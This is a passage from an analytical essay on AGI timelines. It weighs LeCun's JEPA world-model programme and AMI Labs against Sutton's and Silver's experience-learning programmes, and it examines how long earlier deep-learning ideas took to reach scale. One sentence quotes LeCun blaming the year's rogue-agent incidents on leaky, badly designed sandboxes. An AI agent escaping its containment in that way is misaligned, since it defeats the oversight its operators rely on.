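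Long plans are difficult because the predictor's errors build up as it feeds its own predictions back in, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With five possible actions at each step, a ten-step plan has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, candidates. Given a good halfway point, the planner can search two five-step halves separately, which takes only 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 candidates. Robots choose among continuous movements and sample candidates rather than trying them all, but they benefit from halfway points for the same reason.

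Hierarchical planning supplies those halfway points. In LeCun's example, a man in his New York office wants to get to Paris. A high-level model with a coarse timescale sets the first step, getting to the airport. A lower level selects a taxi, and a still lower one gets him down to the street. Each level gives the one below it a subgoal. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, made hierarchical planning one of the programme's central aims.

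### What the experiments have shown

I-JEPA, from 2023, learned from still images and involved no actions. V-JEPA extended the approach to video, training the network to predict the representation of a full clip from a version with parts hidden. LeCun says it acquired "some level of common sense", citing a study of intuitive physics. That is useful evidence about what the network represents, but a system can recognise physically impossible motion without being able to handle objects.

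V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was the first in the series to control robots. According to its abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the team first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video without action data, then trained an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The team then ran this version on Franka robot arms in two laboratories, where it picked up and placed objects using pictures as goals. They had collected no data from those robots and had given the model no training or reward for those tasks.

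V-JEPA 2 correctly identified the movement in 77.3% of clips in one standard video test set. In predicting a person's next action in a kitchen, it had a recall-at-5 of 39.7, meaning the right answer was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. It scored 84.0 on a test of questions about videos, but only after the team connected it to a language model.

These results support LeCun's claim that a system can learn a good deal by watching, but they fit less well with a comparison he often makes. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from its training text, and he concludes that text alone is not enough. V-JEPA 2 was trained on video lasting over 60 times as long, yet it can do far less than the child. Internet video carries less detail than the optic nerve, and the child also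 chooses where to look and what to touch. If these differences explain the gap, much of what is missing is the child's own action, which more video will not supply.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a harder robot test, in which a Franka arm had to pick up an object and place it, given only a single picture of the finished task. The 2025 model, V-JEPA 2-AC, planning at one level, never succeeded, while a hierarchical planner succeeded 70% of the time. The task is difficult because the arm has to move away from the goal first. If the picture shows the cup and the arm at the far end of the table, the arm must go the other way to fetch the cup, so its distance from the goal increases over the few steps that a short-range planner considers. This result does not contradict the earlier demonstration, because a robot that receives a picture of each intermediate stage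 does not have this problem.

The hierarchical system trained world models at several time scales. The coarse model's predictions became subgoals for the finer one, as LeCun described in 2022. But all the models used the same representation, so the upper level predicted further ahead without representing the scene more abstractly. *H-JEPA* (October 2026) gives each level its own representation, with longer time steps and more abstraction at higher levels, and trains all the levels together. The researchers found that it beat single-level planning with a fraction of the computation.

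JEPAs also now take less computing power to train and run. LeWorldModel, published in March 2026, has only 15 million weights and learns directly from pixels. 鉅亨網 reports that it has a 96% success rate on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and plans up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. Other groups have quickly taken up LeWorldModel. *JEPA-x* (2026) uses it as the baseline to improve on, and the skill-planning paper builds its world model on it.

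Outside groups do not always use the method as LeCun intends. *MA-JEPA* combines it with reinforcement learning, which he tells researchers to abandon. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes JEPA-VLA, which feeds the representations learned by a video JEPA into an existing robot model descended from language models. If this becomes the usual arrangement, JEPA will have succeeded as a component of such models, and LeCun will have been wrong that it would replace them.

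Robustness is still a problem. According to the headline of Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's target but showed that current models are brittle. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* lists work on representations that collapse at test time. It also cites evidence in LeCun's favour, including a study which found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes its representations useful for action.

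The boldest recent claim for a JEPA-style approach is that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. LeCun and Balestriero made this claim in a study posted on 29 October, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. The better picture would matter a great deal if it carried over to useful tasks, but a language model can represent a scene poorly and still write the software that controls the robot in it.

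### How much of the 2022 plan exists

In the abstract of his 2022 paper, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could reason and plan over several time horizons. Benzon reproduces the abstract in *yann lecun a path towards autonomous machine intelligence*. LeCun also wanted machines to learn "largely by observation" and to plan in ways compatible with gradient descent, according to yschoe (2022), in *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*. Researchers have now built small versions of several parts of the proposed system.

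| Aim in 2022 | Best evidence by November 2026 | State |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to predict mostly by watching | V-JEPA 2, a million hours of video and 62 of robots | Shown for short robot tasks |
| Plan with a learned world model | LeWorldModel, 96% on Push-T | Shown for simple control tasks |
| Plan at several time scales | 70% on pick-and-place from one picture | Shown on a small scale |
| Represent the world at several levels of abstraction | *H-JEPA* | Shown on a small scale |
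| Act from intrinsic motivation | People supply the goal pictures | Not shown in these experiments |
| Join all the modules in one architecture | LeCun's "long-term vision" in April 2026 | Not yet |

The third row describes a real success, because four years earlier the system was only a diagram. But it is still far from planning the trip to Paris, which takes many hours and involves airlines, traffic and other people. The robot's task takes place on one table, with the goal already photographed. No one has shown that adding levels is enough to get a planner from the tabletop task to the trip.

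### LeCun's dates from 2022 to autumn 2026

LeCun rarely predicts when human-level AI will arrive, and most of the dates he gives are for smaller developments. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. In his Brown lecture he defined intelligence as the ability to do new tasks with little or no training, and said that machines will "eventually" surpass people.

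| Date of statement | What he said | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Research questions and a design | – | None |
| Early 2025 | Three to five years | A new paradigm | 2028–2030 |
| March 2026 | First models "quickly" | AMI Labs' first releases | None |
| April 2026 | "Eventually" | Machines surpass people | None |
| June 2026 | By early 2027 | Everyone sees the need for a new paradigm | Early 2027 |
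| 17 June 2026 | "Not going to happen next year" | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | After 2027 |
| July 2026 | Next year | First industrial use of AMI's model | 2027 |
| 12 October 2026 | "A huge gap to fill" | AI that understands the real world | None |

LeCun made the 17 June remark at the VivaTech conference in Paris. Observer reported him saying there that going beyond current systems requires new paradigms, and that his company's approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". The phrase "country of geniuses" comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so LeCun was ruling out a rival's early date more than offering his own. He also allowed that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". He was firmer when Gamble asked whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, answering "Absolutely no."

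In the autumn, LeCun talked mostly about topics other than timetables. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published by Fortune on 1 October, quotes him as blaming the year's rogue-agent incidents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. This view about engineering is equally compatible with human-level AI in 2030 or 2060. In Seoul on 12 October, he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do untrained, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He added that understanding language "turns out to be easy" by comparison.

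LeCun's statements above give only one date for a new paradigm, and it takes at least two forecasts of the same event to tell whether the date is slipping. As of November 2026, his forecast has between one and a bit more than three years left to run. If he says "three to five years" again in early 2027, the date will have slipped by two years in two years, and the forecast will deserve much less weight.

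LeCun's comments about products are a weak sign of slippage. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports him as indicating that there may be no product for about five years. Counted from the company's founding in December 2025, that means the end of 2030, after the window for the new paradigm closes. But a product can reasonably come later than the idea behind it, and his hope for industrial use in 2027 is evidence against slippage.

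His prediction for early 2027 will be the first that can be checked. He added that recognising the need for a new paradigm would not mean having a solution. Taken literally, the prediction will almost certainly fail, since many researchers at the leading companies believe they already have what they need. A fairer test is whether any of those companies has moved a large part of its main research budget to a different method by then.

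### AMI Labs and its schedule

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue the programme at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that he wanted to raise €500 million (about $586 million). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Observer calls it the largest seed round ever raised by a European start-up, although it is small compared with what language-model developers spend. The investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health-technology company Nabla, runs the business.

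AMI wants to sell systems that control industrial processes, robots and wearable devices, and systems for health care. Nabla gets the technology first. When the funding was announced, LeCun gave no definite date for the first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In July he told the BBC that AMI would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and that he hoped to see it used in 2027, initially in industry, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*.

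FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives a median date of May 2028 for AMI's first public product, model or API, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It notes that AMI had so far published theory but no trained models, and that an exclusive deal such as Nabla's need not lead to a public release. FutureSearch's median could therefore be right even if AMI keeps to its own schedule and a few factories use its model in 2027.

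FutureSearch also gives a 15% chance that AMI will release a world model that beats the leading language models on a widely recognised or independently verified benchmark before 2028. A win by Google's world model would not count.

This 15% looks high next to the release forecast. If the 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of a release before March 2027, and the probability then rises evenly to 50% in May 2028, the chance of a release by the end of 2027 is about 36%. To reach 15% overall, AMI would need a better than 40% chance of winning after a release. An early release would suggest the model worked well, and FutureSearch expects any win to come where language models are weak, such as predicting physical movement. But it also says AMI does not act like a company pursuing a public benchmark win. If the chance of winning after an early release were 15–20%, the total would be 5–7%.

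The forecaster admits to believing in language models, and ranks AMI last among comparable start-ups on every measure. That bias would normally make the estimate too low, but the calculation suggests it is too high. In any case, the forecast has little bearing on LeCun's main claim, because a benchmark win in 2027 could be a narrow success in video prediction, and failure to win by then would be compatible with a new paradigm in 2029.

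### Is the programme on schedule?

Supporters can point to steady progress in the order the 2022 paper would suggest. JEPAs learned from images in 2023 and controlled robots by mid-2025. A more principled method for preventing collapse followed within months, and hierarchical planning worked on a real arm in April 2026. LeCun reports in his slides that more than 1,300 papers mention the architecture, so the work no longer depends on one laboratory. The date he gave for a new paradigm has not yet arrived, and one would hope to see small models like these training stably a year or two before it.

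Sceptics can reply that the tasks are still very simple. A 70% success rate on pick-and-place is impressive for a robot that has never practised, but no factory would accept it. Google DeepMind's robotics model reached 96% on the Mercedes-Benz lines, though the two rates are not directly comparable because that model did not have to work from a single picture in an unfamiliar laboratory. Still, AMI hopes to enter industry in 2027, and its customers will compare success rates regardless of method. Most of the JEPA results above are comparisons with earlier JEPAs or other planners. FutureSearch found qualitative progress in world models but no head-to-head wins over language models.

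Much of the disagreement is about which event the schedule predicts. If JEPA is the right idea, discovery time, the wait for a key idea that works on a small scale, may already be over. It would have ended with V-JEPA 2 or the hierarchical planner of April 2026, leaving only the development lag. But a small demonstration cannot show beforehand that an idea is the right one. Karpathy's Universe project had agents operating computers, but it produced no further progress for years. The JEPA results raise the probability that discovery has happened, and a forecaster should give that possibility some weight without assuming it.

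The programme could succeed without producing AGI. A robot that clears any dinner table would satisfy LeCun's complaint about current AI and still be unable to run a company. LeCun now seems to expect a combination of language models and world models. 鉅亨網 describes a design in which a language model handles language, code and mathematics while a world model predicts physical consequences and plans, and LeBrun calls the two technologies complementary. At Brown, however, LeCun told researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on language models at all. The language-model half of the combination already exists and is improving quickly, so if the combination works, the world model would be more an added component than a replacement for the transformer.

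## What timetable do programmes built on learning from experience claim?

Sutton puts the chance of human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. In 2023 he and John Carmack, the video-game programmer and founder of the AI company Keen Technologies, set a 2030 target, but only for a prototype that shows "signs of life". David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which has raised far more money than Keen. Its lead investors call the timeline uncertain.

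| Date of statement | Who | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | Sutton | Human-level AI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never |
| September 2023 | Sutton and Carmack | Prototype showing "signs of life" | 2030 |
| September 2023 | Carmack | "Something really big and important" in public view | 2029–2031 |
| 2025 | Sutton | Human-like intelligence | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| April 2025 | Silver and Sutton | Superhuman agents that learn mainly from experience | – |
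| 2026 | Silver's investors | Superintelligence | "Uncertain" |

### Why Sutton would not start from a language model

Sutton's objection to language models starts from their lack of a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against what happens. Patel suggested treating a language model's knowledge as a prior, a first guess that later experience can correct. Sutton replied that a guess has to be about something, and that if a model only predicts text and has no goal, there is no right thing for it to say, so experience can't correct the guess.

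That reply is stronger against a pure text predictor than against the models of 2026, which get a goal from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Sutton's objection still applies to work that nobody has written a test for, which includes most jobs.

Many of those jobs also pay off late. Patel gave the example of a start-up that might earn its founder a billion dollars after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, a method he invented. The agent keeps a value function *V*, which estimates the future reward from any situation, and after each step it computes an error. In its simplest form, this is:

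error = reward just received + *V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

A founder might put her chance of success at 2%, then raise it to 5% after signing her first customer. A learning agent in her place would treat the increase as an error of +3 percentage points in its earlier estimate and reinforce whatever it did to win the customer, even though no money has arrived. A chess agent can correct bad estimates over millions of games, but a founder sees one final result in ten years, so her estimates could stay wrong for a long time.

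Sutton also argued that the world is too big to teach an agent everything in advance. New employees become useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and he wants an agent to store such knowledge in its weights as it works. Patel agreed that AI needs this ability, regardless of its starting point.

Patel's best argument for starting from human knowledge came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps that nobody could work out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton accepted this account but called the copying a small addition to trial and error. He thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

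If Sutton is right about squirrels, the development lag would be short, because an agent that learns as well as a squirrel would need little further work to reach AGI. If Patel is right, most of what separates people from squirrels is inherited knowledge, and language models already contain a great deal of it. The lag could then also be short if someone can combine such an agent with a language model.

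### Sutton's odds for 2030 and 2040

In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from about 2014, Sutton gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never comes. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that he repeated the 2030 and 2040 figures when he won the award.

The date has not slipped in a decade, which is unusual for AI forecasts. But repeating the same odds after ten years without human-level AI amounts to becoming more optimistic. Suppose that at the start of 2015 Sutton had spread his 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 evenly over the intervening years. By 2025, about 17 of those percentage points would have been assigned to years that had passed without it. The chance by 2030 should then have fallen to 10%, and the chance by 2040 to 40%. By keeping his figures at 25% and 50%, he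 made human-level AI by 2030 two and a half times as likely as his old forecast implied. He may have had good reasons, since AI improved enormously in that decade, or he may just have repeated two round numbers.

His reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. A chart in the slides shows the computing power that $1,000 buys doubling every 18 months, which would multiply it by about a thousand between 2015 and 2030. BetaKit reported the same reasoning in 2025. Cheaper computing is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't explain why the halfway point should be 2040 rather than 2032 or 2060.

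In the same slides, Sutton projected that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025. He had extended a trend in programs that chose moves by sampling possible games. AlphaGo added deep networks that improved by playing against themselves, and it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about Sutton's judgement. But this one was about nine years too late because a new method broke the trend, and he now expects AI in general to need new methods.

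His odds cover human-level AI by any method, not just his own programme. He doubts that language models will lead to "full intelligence", so he presumably assigns most of the probability to other methods, but it is unclear how much of that goes to his own approach.

### The 2030 prototype

Sutton joined Keen in September 2023. Taproot Edmonton covered the announcement under the headline *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*, but he and Carmack said they were working on a "genuine AI prototype". The headline of Thubron's report, *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, also overstates the goal. In the article itself, Sutton named 2030 as a target for a "prototype AI to show signs of life".

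A prototype of this kind would end the discovery time, but the whole development lag would still follow. If the prototype arrived in 2030 and AGI in 2040, the lag would be ten years. That figure is only a rough guide, because 2030 is a target and 2040 is an even-odds date. The lag could be much longer. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, with a new kind of search added. AlphaGo appeared more than twenty years after TD-Gammon.

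Thubron quotes Carmack as expecting something big and important to be "publicly visible" in six to eight years, or between 2029 and 2031. Carmack said that not much was left to do, but admitted that nobody could yet see a solution. His wording is loose enough that the forecast might be met by an agent that learned a new video game in an hour or by one that could run a company.

"Signs of life" is nearly as vague. If Keen had a robot in 2030 that could learn simple household tasks and remember them, it could reasonably claim success, and a sceptic could just as reasonably disagree. For the target to count as a forecast, Sutton and Carmack would have to name a task, a time limit for learning it and a passing score.

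Keen had raised only $20 million by then. At the announcement, Sutton called it "audacious" for a small team to compete with companies that spend billions, and then lowered the aim to making a contribution.

### The Alberta Plan

Sutton's research programme is more specific than his dates. In 2022 he published the Alberta Plan with two University of Alberta colleagues, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. The plan's twelve stages run from learning continually with a fixed set of inputs, through prediction, control and planning, to complete prototype agents. In 2025 Sutton told BetaKit that "we think we have a plan, a working plan".

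The plan puts its twelve stages in order but gives no durations, so the required pace can only be calculated from the other dates. Completing the stages one after another between 2022 and 2030 would mean finishing one every eight months, while a 2040 deadline would allow 18 months for each. Teams can work on several stages at once, and a prototype might not need all of them. But these are research problems, and a single hard one could take up all the available time.

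Some of the technical problems these programmes face have been unsolved for a long time. In his slides from about 2014, Sutton wanted robots to learn by predicting and controlling the stream of data from their own sensors and movements. The first problem he wanted to solve was "efficient, online, off-policy parameter learning". Online means that the robot learns as the data arrive. Off-policy means that it learns about one way of behaving while it behaves in another, as a driver on the motorway might learn what a side road would have been like from glimpses of it. He hoped to use the solution to solve four more problems: how to represent the current situation, how to plan, how to decide what knowledge to keep, and how to make the system curious.

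As of September 2025, Sutton still considered the problem of representation open. He told Patel that researchers had no good automatic methods for making what a system learns in one situation carry over properly to another. When modern networks generalise well, he said, it is because people kept adjusting them until they did. Training a network on something new also often destroys what it learned before, which is a serious fault in an agent meant to learn throughout its life.

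Patel replied that language models were generalising more and more widely, from simple sums to olympiad problems and from sloppy code to designs that programmers like. Sutton was not persuaded, because nobody knows exactly what the models saw in training. He is right that this makes the evidence hard to interpret. But that does not advance his own programme, and three years into its plan, he described one of its basic requirements as unsolved.

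His odds also fit the plan poorly. A 25% chance over the five years to 2030 is about 5.6% a year, while going from 25% to 50% over the next ten years takes only about 4% a year. If Sutton had derived these odds from a programme that aims at its first prototype in 2030, the yearly chance would probably be low before then and higher afterwards. The plan is therefore better evidence of what Sutton thinks is missing than of when he thinks AGI will come.

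### Silver's company

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton's paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicted that a new generation of agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, which would eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems (summarised in The Decoder, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*). These agents would keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*).

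Silver's own project is more radical. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that starts with no pretraining and no human examples. They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment, and they hope the system will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that runs out, and says he expects attempts to build superintelligence out of language models to fail.

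His evidence comes mostly from Go. According to Huang and Lin, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and raised the program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. Under the Elo formula, a player 1,300 points behind should win about one game in 1,800. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so dropping the human games does not explain the whole gain. And Go's exact rules let the program play as many perfectly simulated games as its computers could handle.

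Other programs from the same tradition did start from human data. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at the highest level, first learned to imitate recorded human matches. Three of the six senior people who joined Ineffable in 2026 had worked on AlphaStar with Silver. So some of the same researchers found it worthwhile to start with imitation in the more complicated game.

These systems were also specialised. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind's MuZero needed separate training for each game. Sutton replied that DeepMind had never tried to build one agent for all of them, and that nothing in reinforcement learning prevents it. He may be right, but a superlearner has to learn many different tasks as a single agent, which those programs never attempted.

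Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in a seed round that valued it at $5.1 billion including the new money, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). That is 55 times what Keen raised in 2022 and slightly more than the previous European seed record, which AMI Labs had set a month earlier. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

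Little information about a date is available. NeuronFeed's *An AI research company building a superlearner to achieve superintelligence* (2026), an automatically generated directory entry, says Ineffable believes superintelligence can come "within years". The entry also praises the company for a "shipped product" while noting that it has no product, so its report of "within years" deserves no weight. Even if the report were accurate, the phrase could mean 2029 or 2045.

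### Could existing models shorten the wait?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicts that most future improvement will come from agents learning from experience. An agent that started as a language model could still fit this prediction if it then learned mainly from experience. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Silver's time at DeepMind, already worked roughly this way, applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model.

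If that approach extends to ordinary work, developers could take a 2026 model that already reads, programs and plans, and add the ability to learn on the job. AGI could then come well before 2040, the year by which Sutton gives it even odds. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and then founded Core Automation, also regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models lack basic learning abilities, but expects superintelligence by 2030.

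Ineffable is giving up this head start, because its agent has to learn for itself what a language model gets from text. Silver's stated route therefore offers no such reason to expect AGI earlier than Sutton does. Ineffable might still be faster if it can automate part of its own research, which could speed up the search for the methods that Sutton says are missing. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, infers that the company will try this from its recent hiring of Junhyuk Oh, who was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

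The earlier date for extended language models depends on solving the problem of forgetting. A model that updates its weights every day at work could gradually lose the knowledge that made it a good starting point. If developers can prevent that, they will have achieved much of the Alberta Plan's goal using language models, which Sutton considers the wrong place to start.

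## How long did earlier deep learning ideas take to reach scale?

Eight of the ideas behind modern AI took between 2 and 26 years to get from a first working version to mass use or a result that changed the field. The four ideas from before 2000 took at least 19 years each, and the four later ones took at most 7, so none took close to the median of 13 years. A forecaster who uses these cases to estimate how long a new paradigm will take to develop has to decide which group it will resemble.

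| Idea | First working version | First result at scale | Lag in years | Main causes of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986, small networks | 2012, AlexNet | 26 | Hardware, then data and attention |
| Q-learning | 1989, Christopher Watkins's thesis | 2013, DeepMind's Atari player | 24 | Further ideas, hardware |
| Convolutional networks | 1989, reading handwritten digits | 2012, AlexNet | 23 | Hardware, data |
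| LSTM | 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2016, Google Translate | 19 | Hardware, further ideas |
| Diffusion | 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues | 2022, public image generators | 7 | Further ideas |
| Transformer | 2017, machine translation | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 | Larger training runs |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017, simulated robots and games | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 | No capable language model yet |
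| Chain of thought | 2022, worked examples in prompts | 2024, OpenAI's o1 | 2 | Further ideas |

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, and gradient descent uses the result to adjust the weights. A convolutional network searches every part of an image for the same small patterns. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, reads a sequence one item at a time and learns what to keep. Q-learning estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can turn pure noise into a new picture. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

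### What caused the delays

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used backpropagation in 1986 to train networks with one or two hidden layers, according to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022). Deep networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications, and the computers of the time were bad at them. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) explains that an ordinary processor worked through instructions in sequence and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel. Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s, but designed most of them for logic programming, then the leading approach. Graphics processors (GPUs), made for video games, later proved well suited to neural networks.

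Hardware cannot explain the whole 26 years. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006, six years before AlexNet, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). GPUs kept getting faster in those six years, but *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the hardware explanation incomplete and notes that the internet made it far cheaper to collect and label data for tasks such as image recognition. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* goes further and suggests that a shortage of good datasets may have held up many of the best-known AI advances of the previous thirty years. AlexNet fits that suggestion, since it became known for its results on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs released only three years earlier.

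Lack of attention also contributed to the delay. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that most machine learning researchers thought deep networks were impractical and theoretically inelegant. They also had a good alternative in kernel machines, which *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) describes as achieving similar results in various applications with much less computation. A researcher with a 1998 computer was probably right to choose a kernel machine. Much of the neglect was therefore a reasonable response to poor hardware, and it is hard to count as a separate cause of delay before GPUs were available.

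Some of the other old ideas also had to be combined with other techniques in new ways. DeepMind's Atari player combined Q-learning with a convolutional network and a method for replaying stored experience. Google Translate used LSTMs in an arrangement researchers developed only in 2014, in which one network encodes the sentence and another generates the translation.

All four older ideas reached scale between 2012 and 2016, so subtracting the year of each idea from 2014 gives its lag to within two years. By the same arithmetic, an equally good idea from 2005 would have had a lag of nine years. The lags mostly reflect when fast GPUs and large datasets became available, so they are closer to one observation than to four. They would be a good guide to the next paradigm only if it also needs something that won't exist for decades.

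The recent delays were shorter partly because the ideas required smaller changes. Learning from human preferences began with Paul Christiano and colleagues, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. The method was used in a mass product once a language model was capable enough to be worth steering. Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length. Both ideas are added components, the smallest kind of paradigm change, and the teams could test them on systems that already worked.

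A forecaster who thinks AGI needs only continual learning can reasonably use the lags of 2 and 5 years for those two components. The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, took 5 years, and backpropagation, which all of deep learning depends on, took 26. These lags are weak evidence because there are only one or two cases for each size of advance. Even so, someone who expects a successor to deep learning should not base their forecast on the lag for chain of thought.

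### How much the dates can move

The choice of start and end dates can change the lag by decades. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematical method behind backpropagation in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. In the comments under Bouchard's 2025 forecast, Bouchard counts 41 years from then to AlexNet, using 2011 as AlexNet's date. Using 2012 gives 42 years. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* dates the revival of deep learning to 2006, when researchers found an efficient way to train deep networks. Counting from 1986, the lag would then be 20 years. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm.

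The table below gives a short and a long reading of each lag.

| Idea | Short reading | Long reading |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 20 (1986 to the 2006 revival) | 43 (1970 to 2013) |
| Q-learning | 24 | 24 |
| Convolutional networks | 9 (1989 to reading bank cheques, 1998) | 32 (a Japanese forerunner of 1980 to AlexNet) |
| LSTM | 19 | 19 |
| Diffusion | 2 (a much better version of 2020 to 2022) | 7 |
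| Transformer | 2 (2017 to Google Search, 2019) | 8 (its attention mechanism, 2014, to ChatGPT) |
| Learning from human preferences | 5 | 14 (agents trained with human feedback, 2008, to ChatGPT) |
| Chain of thought | 2 | 3 (a similar method of 2021 to o1) |
| **Median** | **7** | **16.5** |

With these changes, old and recent ideas no longer separate cleanly. Convolutional networks were reading several million cheques a day by 1998, which was mass use by any ordinary standard, although few people outside banking noticed. Dated that way, they took 9 years to reach scale, less than the 14 years for learning from human preferences on its longer dating. The old ideas still took longer on average, but a forecaster who quotes the median of 13 years should add that equally sensible dates give a median anywhere from 7 to 16 or 17 years.

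### Ideas missing from the list

A list of ideas that have reached scale by 2026 can include one from 2017 only if it took nine years or less. An idea from 2017 that takes 23 years, as convolutional networks did, won't qualify until 2040. The limit is 11 years for ideas from 2015, such as diffusion, and 4 years for ideas from 2022, such as chain of thought. Recent lags would therefore look short even if most good ideas still took decades.

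As a rough check on how much this matters, suppose that recent ideas reach scale at a slow, steady rate. Those that had succeeded by 2026 would then, on average, have used about half of the time available to them. Diffusion used 7 of its 11 years (64%), the transformer and learning from preferences each used 5 of 9 (56%), and chain of thought used 2 of 4 (50%). The average is 56%, which is about what one would see if ideas were still maturing slowly and only the quickest had finished. Four cases are too few to show whether ideas still mature slowly or now mature faster.

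Counting the ideas that have not reached scale would help to settle the matter, and the 2010s produced plenty of them:

- Neural Turing machines (2014) gave a network a separate memory that it learned to read and write.
- Synthetic gradients (2016) let the parts of a network train without waiting for one another.
- Capsule networks (2017), which Hinton championed, were meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together.
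- Model-agnostic meta-learning (2017) prepared a network to learn new tasks from a few examples.
- Neural ordinary differential equations (2018) replaced a network's separate layers with one continuous process, and won a best-paper award at a leading conference.

All five worked on a small scale and attracted a lot of research, but none has changed how developers build the leading AI systems. If we add them to the four recent successes, only four of the nine ideas have reached scale, and the median lag is longer than 7 years, though nobody can yet say by how much. The choice of these five is as debatable as the choice of the original eight, since a less selective list would contain hundreds of failures.

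The older half of the list has the opposite fault, because it includes only ideas that people still used decades later and omits those that spread quickly and then faded. Kernel machines were introduced in the 1990s and widely used within about a decade, before deep learning displaced them. Including them would add a short lag to the older group and weaken the impression that everything took 20 years.

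A forecaster who assumes a new paradigm and asks how long the right one will take to develop should ignore ideas that will never work, but allow for good ideas that mature slowly. A forecaster who asks about a particular programme has to count both the failures and the slow successes. LeCun's V-JEPA 2, for example, controlled robot arms in 2025. If his approach takes as long as the recent successes did, it will reach scale between 2027 and 2032. If it takes as long as the older ones, it will reach scale between 2044 and 2051. It may also never reach scale, as happened with capsule networks.

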